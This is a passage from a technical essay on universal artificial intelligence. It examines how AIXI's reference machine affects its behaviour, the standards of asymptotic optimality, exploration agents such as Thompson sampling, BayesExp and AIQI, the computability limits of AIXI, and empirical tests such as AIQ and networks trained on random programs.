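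The Legg-Hutter score cannot become too easy in this way, because it covers infinitely many environments, but nobody can calculate it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe come closest to a test that can be calculated and does not become too easy, since theirs keeps generating harder environments, but it again needs a universal machine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe abilities and give sample questions rather than a fixed set, so examiners can always write new ones, but two examiners may grade the same system differently. ARC Prize replaces the whole test when systems catch up. Each new version can separate the leading systems again, but ARC-AGI-3 counts actions and the earlier versions did not, so nobody can put a system's results on the old and new tests on one scale.

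## Whether experience can correct a bad reference machine

If experience eventually corrected any bad choice of reference machine, nobody would need to find a natural machine or replace AIXI with another benchmark. Experience comes close to doing this in prediction, because the predictor receives the same data whatever it guesses. An agent's observations, however, test only what its hypotheses predict about the actions it took.

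AIXI is therefore more likely to correct an overestimate of an untried policy than an underestimate. If it overestimates a policy, it tries the policy, gets less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. But it may never follow a policy it underestimates, so it may never get the data that would raise the estimate.

### Where AIXI does recover

AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward. Ergodic Markov decision processes are a broader exception. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, which together with its action determines the probabilities of the next state and reward. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

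Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent comes to act optimally in every finite ergodic process if its effective horizon keeps growing. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry almost all of the discount weight. If exploring a process takes 10,000 steps, exploration would take up all of a 20-step horizon but only around 1% of a million-step horizon, and this share shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. If the horizon stays fixed, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from ever acting optimally, even in an ergodic process.

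The result also requires an agent that considers only ergodic processes. Ordinary AIXI gives some weight to environments with traps, and keeps doing so even if the real world has none.

Hutter's proof relies on his theorem that AIXI matches an informed agent wherever some policy can. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that theorem has caused great confusion because it depends on which policy produced the history. If another policy has explored enough, AIXI can learn to act optimally from the record, so supplied data can help it. However, AIXI's own actions may never produce such a record.

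### Two ways of learning to act optimally

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards that mention no prior. Let V*_μ(h) be the highest value that any policy can have in environment μ after history h. The gap of a policy π is then

V*_μ(h) − V_μ^π(h)

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its gaps up to step t shrinks to zero as t grows. When chance is involved, the convergence in each definition must happen with probability 1.

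Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives 1 and the other always gives 0. A policy pulls the bad arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. If each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the gap is at least 0.05 whenever a bad pull is due, however late, so the policy fails the strong standard. But it meets the weak standard. It makes only 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, and its average gap over that time is about 0.00002.

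### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted this for any prior the agent fixes in advance. AIXI therefore falls short of this standard on every reference machine, however natural.

The proof uses an environment μ with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 on every step. The other action leads into a corridor with no reward, which eventually returns the agent to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. If the agent enters at step t, the steps after the corridor carry at most 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t.

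If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, its true value on entering would shrink towards zero, and by the on-policy guarantee its expected value would too. But AIXI never sees any evidence against μ, so the weight of μ never drops below its initial level w(μ). Staying out earns 1/2 in μ, so AIXI always expects at least w(μ)/2 from staying out. Eventually this would exceed what it expects from entering, and it would stop entering, which contradicts the assumption.

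AIXI therefore enters the corridor for the last time at some step t₀. Suppose a second environment is identical up to t₀, but the corridor action always gives 1 after that. AIXI receives the same observations and makes the same choices, so it stays with the safe action. Its gap is 1/2 on every later step, so it fails even the weak standard. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Giving up on exploration can be sensible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and another action that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to the second action giving 1 from the start. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

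Trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from always playing safe. But if the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever work falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. If the action starts to work at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward forever, even though nothing about its prior looks dogmatic.

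The reference machine affects when AIXI stops exploring and which opportunities it misses, but it misses some with every machine. Asymptotic optimality therefore cannot be a basis for choosing AIXI's machine, since AIXI is not asymptotically optimal with any of them.

### The strong standard and randomness

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments, whatever its prior, if the discount weights are computable. Suppose that in one environment "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, and each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. Playing down six times in a row loses more than a quarter of the value, so a policy that meets the standard must eventually stop doing this. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the sixth consecutive down and every further one give 1. Playing down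 from then on has a value of about 0.77, but the policy never plays six downs in a row again, so it gets at most 0.5.

A randomised policy can escape the argument. Suppose it plays down at step t with probability t^(−1/6). This probability shrinks to zero, and the expected loss shrinks with it. But the chance of six downs in a row is roughly 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so runs of six keep occurring forever.

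*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces an agent called Inq. At each step, Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from exploring for various lengths of time. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded, but nobody could run it, because no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

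The weak standard has limits too. For any deterministic policy that a program can compute, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment that runs the program and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and a reward of 1 for every other action.

Under some discounting rules, there is also no deterministic policy, computable or not, that meets the weak standard. If the weight at step k is 1/(k(k+1)), an agent at step 1,000 places half of its remaining weight on the next 1,000 steps. To find rewards that take that long to unlock, it would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it had already run, so its average gap could not shrink to zero.

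### Agents that keep exploring

Other agents avoid the good enough effect by exploring even when their prior doesn't favour it. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter devised, adds a separate exploration rule to AIXI, using a threshold that falls slowly towards zero.

1. Calculate the most information, on average, that any policy could gain about the environment within the effective horizon.
2. If this exceeds the threshold, follow the most informative policy for the whole horizon.
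3. Otherwise, take one step as AIXI would.
4. Update the weights and repeat.

BayesExp meets the weak standard if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. In the two-armed bandit with the dogmatic prior, where the odds of a trap are 10 to 1, pulling the right arm would reveal whether there is a trap, for an expected information gain of about 0.44 bits. BayesExp pulls that arm once its threshold for exploring falls below this gain, whereas AIXI never pulls it.

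Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, explores by chance.

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights and repeat.

In the same bandit, Thompson sampling draws a world without the trap with probability 1/11, so it tries the right arm after 11 draws on average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves, with no condition on the discounting, that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It does not meet the strong standard, because it can commit to a bad plan for a whole horizon infinitely often.

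Exploration can sacrifice reward even without traps. Suppose one arm is known to give 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give 0. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses nearly 500 in reward. An agent that stays with the known arm loses only 0.01 per pull, so it is ahead of Thompson sampling for roughly the first 50,000 pulls.

Sunehag and Hutter developed a third approach, optimism. The simplest version works with a finite list of deterministic environments.

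1. Remove every environment that contradicts the history.
2. Among the rest, find the one in which the best policy has the highest value.
3. Follow that policy until an observation contradicts the environment, then repeat.

If the list has 100 environments, at most 99 can turn out to be wrong. After the last contradiction, the agent receives exactly the reward it predicted, which is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true environment. This method uses no weights, so it needs no reference machine to set them. But someone has to choose the list. If it contained every computable environment, there would always be one left in which some untried plan earned a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the agent would keep trying such plans. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe optimism as weakly optimal only in a restricted set of environments.

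BayesExp and Thompson sampling eventually correct a bad prior, but the reference machine affects how long this takes. Suppose a machine makes the trap 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as its absence. Switching to this machine would cause a predictor to make at most about 100 extra mistakes, but Thompson sampling would need about 10³⁰ draws, on average, before it tried the right arm.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

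All of these agents keep a set of hypotheses about their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced an agent called AIQI, whose hypotheses are instead rules for directly predicting how much reward each action will bring.

1. For each possible action, predict the total discounted reward over the next H steps if the agent takes that action and then continues as usual.
2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest prediction. With probability τ, pick an action at random.
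3. Once the rewards have arrived, use them to update the weights of the prediction rules.

The agent can check a prediction only after H steps. AIQI therefore splits its history into N interleaved records, each with one prediction every N steps, so the result of each prediction is available before the next one in the same record.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance ε above 0, one can set AIQI up so that its gap eventually stays at or below ε plus an error that vanishes with time. This holds with probability 1 in every environment of the class. The table gives the conditions for a discount factor γ, with an example.

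| Setting | Condition | With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of random actions, τ | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Levels for rounding total rewards | at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 2,000 |
| Steps predicted, H | all but ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight | 149 |
| Spacing of predictions, N | at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ | 226 |

This result is weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, since the gap need not shrink to zero. AIQI never stops taking random actions, and these continue to reduce its reward. The proof assumes that each reward is weighted at a fixed fraction of the one before, though it extends to weights that fall faster.

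The theorem's main assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's prediction rules must include the correct one for every environment in the class. This is circular, because the correct rule depends on AIQI's actions, which depend on its rules. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. This restricts the class to environments that a program with the oracle can simulate. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds for any positive weights on the prediction rules.

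AIQI also comes within ε of the highest value in the universal mixture, judged from whatever history it has reached. This holds even if the mixture is dogmatic and predicts a trap for any agent that deviates from a particular policy. AIQI's random actions deviate from that policy, so by the time it comes this close, it has tested for the trap. Either there was no trap, and the mixture no longer gives it any weight, or AIQI is already in it and no policy can do better.

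AIQI can learn less than AIXI from a history that another policy produced. It may learn which action is best for an agent that then continues with that policy. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to act optimally in cases where AIXI would succeed with the same history.

### Two doors

An agent in a trap automatically satisfies asymptotic optimality, because the standard compares it only with policies that start in the same trap. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they defined the standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* likewise notes that an agent which destroys itself on the first step, and gets zero reward whatever it does afterwards, counts as asymptotically optimal.

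Suppose an agent chooses between two doors at every step. The left door always gives a reward of 0.6. The agent is 99% sure that the right door leads to a pit with reward 0 forever, and assigns the remaining 1% probability to a room with reward 1 forever. Opening the left door gives the agent no evidence about what is behind the right one.

| Policy | Reward per step if there is a pit | Reward per step if there is a room | Expected reward per step | Asymptotically optimal in both cases? |
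| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Right at once | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Yes |

The agent that always goes left fails because its gap would stay at 0.4 forever if the room existed. The agent that goes right passes, although it expects a sixtieth of the reward. Making the pit more probable doesn't change either result, because the standard doesn't depend on probabilities.

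The standard also sets no deadline for trying the right door. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that goes left 100 times and then opens the right door has a value of about 0.597 at the start, almost as much as one that always goes left. But when it is time to open the right door, the agent has to give up an expected 0.6 for an expected 0.01.

AIXI goes left here whether its 99% credence comes from good evidence or from a badly chosen reference machine. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually goes right in both cases. The behavior that corrects for a bad machine would therefore also send a well-informed agent into the pit.

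### Exploring until destruction

With only two possibilities, one visit to the right door is enough to tell which is true, but no finite number of attempts is enough when every computable environment is possible. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped trying a plan after n attempts, it would miss the reward in an environment that is identical so far but gives reward 1 forever after attempt n + 1.

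The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to approach the maximum reward forever. If there were one, the agent might find it and have no reason to look further.

Suppose that some plan available in a recurring situation has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. The agent keeps trying it, so it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually left without access to any such plan. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its abilities. A slightly weaker version of this result holds for weakly optimal agents. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq are all either destroyed or incapacitated, even without the assumption about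 maximum reward.

AIQI's random actions have the same effect. With two actions and the settings in the table, it takes each action on average at least once every 4,000 steps. If one action is always fatal, AIQI has at most a 37% chance of surviving 4,000 steps.

Cohen and two colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given their theorem. One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, and never tested it.

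### A criterion that counts the cost of traps

To settle the matter, a criterion must give the same result on every reference machine and count the reward an agent loses by entering a trap. Regret, the total reward an agent gives up compared with the policy that would have been best from the start, meets both requirements. If the right door leads to a pit, an agent that goes right at once has a regret of 600 over 1,000 steps. If it leads to the room, an agent that always goes left has a regret of 400.

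Ideally, regret would grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. No policy achieves this for both versions of the right door. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that it can be achieved in recoverable environments, where the loss from acting badly up to some step and then switching to the best policy shrinks to zero as time goes on. With suitable discounting, the regret of any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean then grows more slowly than time. Experience therefore makes up for a bad prior in recoverable environments, but somebody has to know that the world is recoverable before letting the agent explore.

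One could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which requires no probabilities. This rule favours the left door, where the agent loses at most 0.4 per step, compared with 0.6 for the other door. But it cannot rank deterministic policies over all computable environments. For each such policy, some environment gives reward 0 forever after the policy's first action and 1 forever after any other first action, so all these policies have the same worst-case regret.

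*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* leaves open which criterion is right. It says that a guarantee that holds after a definite number of steps would be preferable, but concludes that this is impossible without further assumptions. Such assumptions have to exclude some environments or bring in knowledge from outside the agent.

Cohen and colleagues take the second course with an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more often it defers. If its horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's actual policy, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. If the mentor always goes left, Mentee can meet this standard without ever opening the right door.

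But Mentee still plans with its own prior whenever it does not defer. If its reference machine made the room, rather than the pit, 99% probable, Mentee could walk through the right door before the mentor had shown it anything. A mentor removes the need for reckless experiments, but it does not protect the agent if its prior makes a ruinous action look best.

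## Using AIXI to judge computable systems

Mentee, like AIXI, is a formula that no computer can run. People who call AIXI a standard want to apply it to systems that do run, so they need a way to compare a program with an agent whose actions nobody can calculate.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, measured how incomputable AIXI is. Some incomputable quantities are "limit computable", which means that a program can keep revising its answer and get as close as we like to the right one, but never indicates how close it is. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer could not approximate it.

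AIXI is provably not computable on any reference machine. If it were, a program could simulate it, so there would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the first different action. AIXI gets no reward there, and by the on-policy guarantee it comes to expect almost none. But every observation is consistent with this environment, so the environment keeps at least its initial weight, say one in a million. AIXI can therefore expect a reward of at least one millionth from doing something else. Eventually this is more than it expects from continuing, so AIXI would have to choose a different action from the one it chooses, which is a contradiction.

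The computing power an agent needs depends on whether it must find the best policy or only one whose value is within some ε of the best. The table gives upper bounds.

| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit computable with the help of a halting device | Limit computable |

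A halting device is an imaginary machine that decides whether any program ever stops. Ties make the best policy harder to find than a nearly best one. If the values of two actions agree to a thousand decimal places, a program cannot determine whether they differ further on. An agent that accepts a loss of up to 0.01 doesn't have to settle this. So AIXI is sure to meet Leike and Hutter's condition for an ideal only if we accept actions that may be slightly worse than the best.

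Even then, an agent that has to act by a deadline may have only a bad preliminary answer. Leike and Hutter also construct a reference machine on which every computable policy falls at least 1/9 short of AIXI's value after some history, because a policy that stayed closer than that after every history would solve the halting problem.

### Neth's dilemma

Like AIXI, Solomonoff's method of prediction depends on a reference machine and is incomputable. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as a "gold standard" for induction despite being incomputable. Defenders of the method reply that predictions on different machines converge as data come in, so the choice of machine matters only for a while. They also reply that computers can approximate the method, for instance by searching for short programs for a limited time. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues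 that these two replies undermine each other.

Solomonoff priors converge because they agree on which events have probability zero. Two priors that agree on this will almost surely come to agree on everything else as they receive the same data. But an approximation that people can use has to be computable, and an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows what a computable prior must leave out:

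1. Take any computable prior p and build a sequence D bit by bit. At each step, calculate which bit p considers more probable, and add the other one. If p considers them equally probable, add a 0.
2. D is computable, because p is.
3. p never gives the next bit of D a probability above 1/2, so the probability it gives to the first n bits is at most 2⁻ⁿ. It therefore gives the whole sequence probability zero.
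4. A different computable prior can give D a positive probability. If the data follow D, that prior will learn to predict them and p will not.

Two approximations can thus disagree forever, even if they start out almost identical. Suppose a second predictor gives D a weight of 0.1% and otherwise uses p. At the start, the two predictors' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. If the data follow D, then after 20 bits the second predictor gives a probability of at least 99.9% to D continuing, while p still gives the next bit a probability of at most 1/2. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that generalises this. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

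Relying on convergence means accepting that the method is incomputable. Anyone who relies on approximations instead has to defend the choice of machine again. They also have to defend the method of approximation, even if everyone agrees on a natural machine, because two methods can diverge when they start from the same machine.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree on which events are impossible. Neth answers that they would then all rule out the same computable sequence in advance, although the method was supposed to learn every computable pattern. A defender could also say that one's real beliefs are the incomputable prior, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a person or a machine can have an incomputable prior. Subjective Bayesians can accept the whole argument, since they never expected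 people to converge without shared assumptions.

One could also object that D is contrived, because the world would have to run p and then do the opposite. This objection seems fair for a predictor of the weather, but it is weaker for a predictor whose opponent has a copy of its program. Adding D to the predictor's hypotheses does not solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor has a contrary sequence of its own. Ebtekar and colleagues add that including many such sequences would make a predictor drastically slower.

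The dilemma is less damaging to AIXI than it seems, because convergence never protected AIXI from a bad reference machine. The remaining question is whether approximations are useful, which depends on what people want from them. Neth's argument concerns priors that people adopt as a guide, but someone can measure a system against AIXI without adopting AIXI's prior.

### Comparisons in one direction

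Ebtekar and colleagues propose using the incomputable predictor as a baseline for measuring how far real systems fall short. This is possible because a computer can approach Solomonoff's probabilities from below. As Leike and Hutter explain, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to the total each time a program finishes printing the data. The total never falls, so at any moment it is a lower bound on the ideal predictor's probability for the data.

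Suppose a trained system has a loss of 5,000 bits on some data, and someone finds a 1,000-bit program that prints the data. The ideal predictor then has a loss of at most 1,000 bits, so the system is at least 4,000 bits worse. Switching to another reference machine with a compiler constant of 500 bits would still leave a gap of at least 3,500 bits. So even though the ideal predictor is incomputable, we can show that the system falls short of it on either machine.

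This kind of comparison can prove that a predictor is bad, but no general method can prove that one is close to the ideal. Some of the programs still running may yet print the data, and nobody can tell in general which ones will.

It also doesn't carry over to agents, since a compiler constant of two bits was enough to make the dogmatic AIXI lose more than half of its reward.

### A table of AIXI's first 459 actions

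For agents, Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Write Γ(k) for the sum of the discount weights from step k onwards. If two policies act identically for the first k steps, their values at the start differ by at most

Γ(k+1)/Γ(1)

in every environment. They expect the same rewards up to step k, and all later rewards together carry only this share of the weight.

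If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the rewards after step k carry 0.99^k of the total weight. This share first falls below 0.01 at k = 459, where it is about 0.0099. So a program could store AIXI's actions for the first 459 steps in a table, repeat a single action forever afterwards, and still score within 0.01 of AIXI. The program is computable because the table is finite.

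The proof shows only that a suitable table exists, and nobody could make it. Even if the agent observed only a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, the table would need about 10¹³⁸ entries, one for every sequence of rewards the agent might have received. There is also no program that can compute AIXI's actions in general to fill in those entries.

This theorem is partly reassuring for the use of AIXI as a benchmark. Computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the top of the scale, which fits the picture of AIXI as an endpoint that real systems could approach. But the theorem puts no limit on the size or running time of the programs that achieve these scores, so it gives no reason to think that a program of practical size could come close.

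Hutter compares AIXItl with other programs of the same length and speed, but this comparison doesn't show how far AIXItl falls short of AIXI for any particular limits on length and computation time.

The theorem also shows that the score depends mostly on an agent's early steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 1,000 contributes less than 0.00005, so an agent that spends 1,000 steps learning and then acts perfectly forever gets almost no credit for its later success. A factor of 0.999 would give this agent up to 0.37 for that success, but would also extend the table from 459 steps to 4,603. Anyone who wants to measure lasting ability therefore has to choose both the discount factor and the machine carefully.

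A near-perfect score also does not guarantee near-perfect behaviour later on. On the machine described above, staying within 1/9 of AIXI's value would solve the halting problem, so no computable policy can do it. Some computable policy nevertheless scores within 0.01 of AIXI, because the score measures value at the start, when the histories on which that policy fails are either improbable or far in the future.

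The table inherits its reference machine too, so one copied from a dogmatic AIXI would do almost exactly as badly as that AIXI.

### Estimating the score by sampling

Legg and Veness turned the Legg-Hutter score into a practical test in 2011 and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test generates random programs, treats each one as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments count for more in the average, and nobody has to calculate their complexity. By contrast, an earlier test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, the C-test, had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of a 15-symbol program.

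The reference machine was BF, a programming language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. Legg and Veness chose it because a random string of its symbols is nearly always easy to turn into a valid program. In each round, the environment program read the agent's recent actions and wrote a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They discarded the roughly 10% of programs that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps in a round.

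Most tests averaged 10,000 samples. With plain sampling, that average would have a standard error of at most 1 point on this scale. To reduce the error, Legg and Veness sorted programs by features such as length and sampled more from the groups in which rewards varied most, which made the test roughly four times as efficient. Programs of at most 10 symbols made up almost 40% of the valid environments but only about 20% of those sampled this way.

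They tested six agents:

- Random chose its actions at random.
- Freq usually chose the action with the best average reward so far and ignored its observations.
- Q(0) learned by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action after each observation.
- Q(λ) also gave credit for a reward to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) was a version of Q(λ) that adjusted its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximated AIXI. It predicted what would happen next from a limited number of recent symbols, called the context depth, and used randomly simulated futures to choose an action.

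With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents finished in the order of this list, with Random scoring 0 and MC-AIXI scoring highest. The length of the test affected the ranking, as the discount rate did. In shorter runs the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI no longer came first. Its more complex model of the world seemed to take longer to learn, and attempts to modify the agent to do as well in short runs failed.

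Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's resources. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Increasing the context depth seemed to stop helping at 8, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure. This is some evidence that a better approximation of AIXI scores higher, at least on this reference machine. The test can't show how much further the score could rise, because AIXI is incomputable and so can't be tested.

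To find out how much the reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on BF's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20. They also enlarged the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same.

All of these are small edits to a single language, and Legg and Veness expected larger changes to matter. A machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They called BF a single data point, but took some hope from its being the first and only machine they had tried. Their results are reasonable evidence that an ordinary machine can rank simple agents sensibly, but they provide no evidence about machines like the dogmatic one, because none of the edits resembled it.

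Another test from that time shows how much the choice of environments matters. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found that people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning in worlds of three, six or nine states with random connections. Legg and Veness suspect that such patternless worlds suit algorithms more than people. Their own environments may have the same problem, since many BF programs looked incomprehensible to them once they reached 30 symbols.

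### Networks trained on random programs

More recent work tries to make a computable system resemble the ideal predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on the output of random programs:

1. Generate a random program and run it for up to 1,000 steps with 200 cells of memory.
2. Record up to 256 symbols of its output.
3. Train the network to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

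They repeated this in 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. The programs were in BrainPhoque, a variant of BF with seven instructions, and were not part of the networks' input.

If programs are chosen by coin tosses, their outputs are samples from Solomonoff's prior. A network that predicts these samples as well as possible makes the same predictions as the prior. With limits on program length, running time and output, the network's target is a computable version of the prior, which approaches the original as the limits grow. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right predictions and that training finds them. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, so they also ran experiments with five kinds of network in three sizes.

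Larger networks predicted better. Every network also had a lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. The networks didn't necessarily beat Solomonoff's method, because the bound counts only that one program, and every other program that prints the same sequence lowers the ideal predictor's loss further. As in the one-sided comparisons above, the networks' distance from the ideal is unknown.

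A second experiment used random sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The best predictor for these sequences is computable, which allowed an exact comparison. After training on them, a large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched the best predictor. But when the test sequences were 1,024 bits long, four times the training length, the transformers failed and an older type of network called an LSTM did best. So the transformers had learned to predict almost perfectly at familiar lengths, but had not learned a rule that also worked on longer sequences.

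Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better than before on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs contain generally useful patterns. They add that they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. Putnam's argument rules out universality, because a trained network is itself a computable predictor and so has a contrary sequence like D.

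Here the choice of machine is a practical decision. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that choosing instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to using some other universal machine with fair coin tosses. They also note that their machine is not guaranteed to make tasks that matter to people probable, while language models are trained on text written by people, which reflects such tasks. For a predictor, the freedom to pick a convenient machine is mostly an advantage, but the same freedom makes the dogmatic prior possible.

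In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing sequence predictor, and discuss evidence for and against this. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two newer projects. In one, Cowsik and colleagues (2026) let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network. In the other, Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate the related principle of choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

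Ebtekar and colleagues also point out a gap in the explanation. Fitting the training sequences, even perfectly, does not determine what a network does on sequences it has not seen. If it does well on those too, it must have had a suitable preference before training, perhaps for functions that small circuits can compute. That preference acts as a reference machine, but nobody chose it for that purpose, and nobody can read off the weights it gives to environments.

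### What good prediction shows about an agent

Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks only make predictions and take no actions, so their experiments contain no traps and no decisions about when to explore. Making an agent from such a network requires adding planning. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far current methods of turning language models into agents add planning in the way AIXI's design suggests.

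The two-armed bandit shows why a low prediction loss isn't enough. Suppose a network learns to predict perfectly a million records in which the agent always pulls the left arm and receives 0.4. Its forecast for the right arm then depends entirely on the biases it had before training. A planner that uses the network will switch arms if that forecast is 0.9 and pull left forever if it is 0. Both versions of the network have the same loss on every record, so no test on such records can distinguish the good agent from the bad one.

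Language models learn from far richer data, which include many accounts of what happened when people tried different things, but these accounts record other people's choices. Genewein and colleagues mention that observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because it may not reveal what causes what. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the records will show many deaths after treatment. A network can predict those deaths correctly, but an agent that plans with its predictions may wrongly refuse to give the drug.

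A direct test would let trained systems choose their own actions in sampled environments, as AIQ did with simpler agents. It would show whether they explore and how much reward they lose by doing so, but their scores would still depend on the reference machine used to generate the environments.

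## Universal agents that are part of their world

The Legg-Hutter score and the tests based on it keep the agent and its environment apart, so nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to a video game, where the player watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. A real agent runs on hardware that heat, damage or other agents can alter. Critics therefore object that AIXI is the wrong ideal for an agent that is part of its world. This embeddedness objection is closely related to Bennett's charge of computational dualism.

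### What AIXI cannot represent

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can work in either of two rooms. The safe room gives a reward of 0.6 per step. The other gives 0.7, but radiation there will soon corrupt the robot's planning program, after which the robot will act at random and receive 0.3 per step. The safe room is better, but AIXI chooses the other one because its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every future step. No environment in its class can contradict this assumption, because environments only determine the responses to actions. Earlier damage wouldn't correct the assumption either, since AIXI updates only on those responses and not on which actions it took.

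AIXI can represent some physical dangers, but not damage to the process that chooses its actions. The environments it considers include some that end, so it can predict that a falling anvil would stop its rewards. It can also treat an unreliable motor as part of the environment.

AIXI also cannot represent another AIXI exactly. Its class contains the environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. This includes the universal mixture ξ, but not the agent that plans with ξ. Suppose an AIXI never randomises, and some program could approach its action probabilities from below. After any history, one action has probability 1 and the rest have 0, so we could find AIXI's choice by running the program until its estimate for one action exceeded 1/2. AIXI would then be computable, which it isn't. So a world that contains another AIXI is generally outside the class too.

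The on-policy guarantee holds only if the mixture gives the true environment some positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition fails when two AIXIs interact, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other. It is met when an AIXI faces only computable opponents in a computable world. But real programs have a similar difficulty, because two programs of equal size cannot each fully simulate the other.

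Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve this. If player 2 considers player 1's actual policy, player 2's beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Player 1's class may then be missing this new policy, and adding it may change player 1's policy in turn. The class has to contain the best responses to itself from the start.

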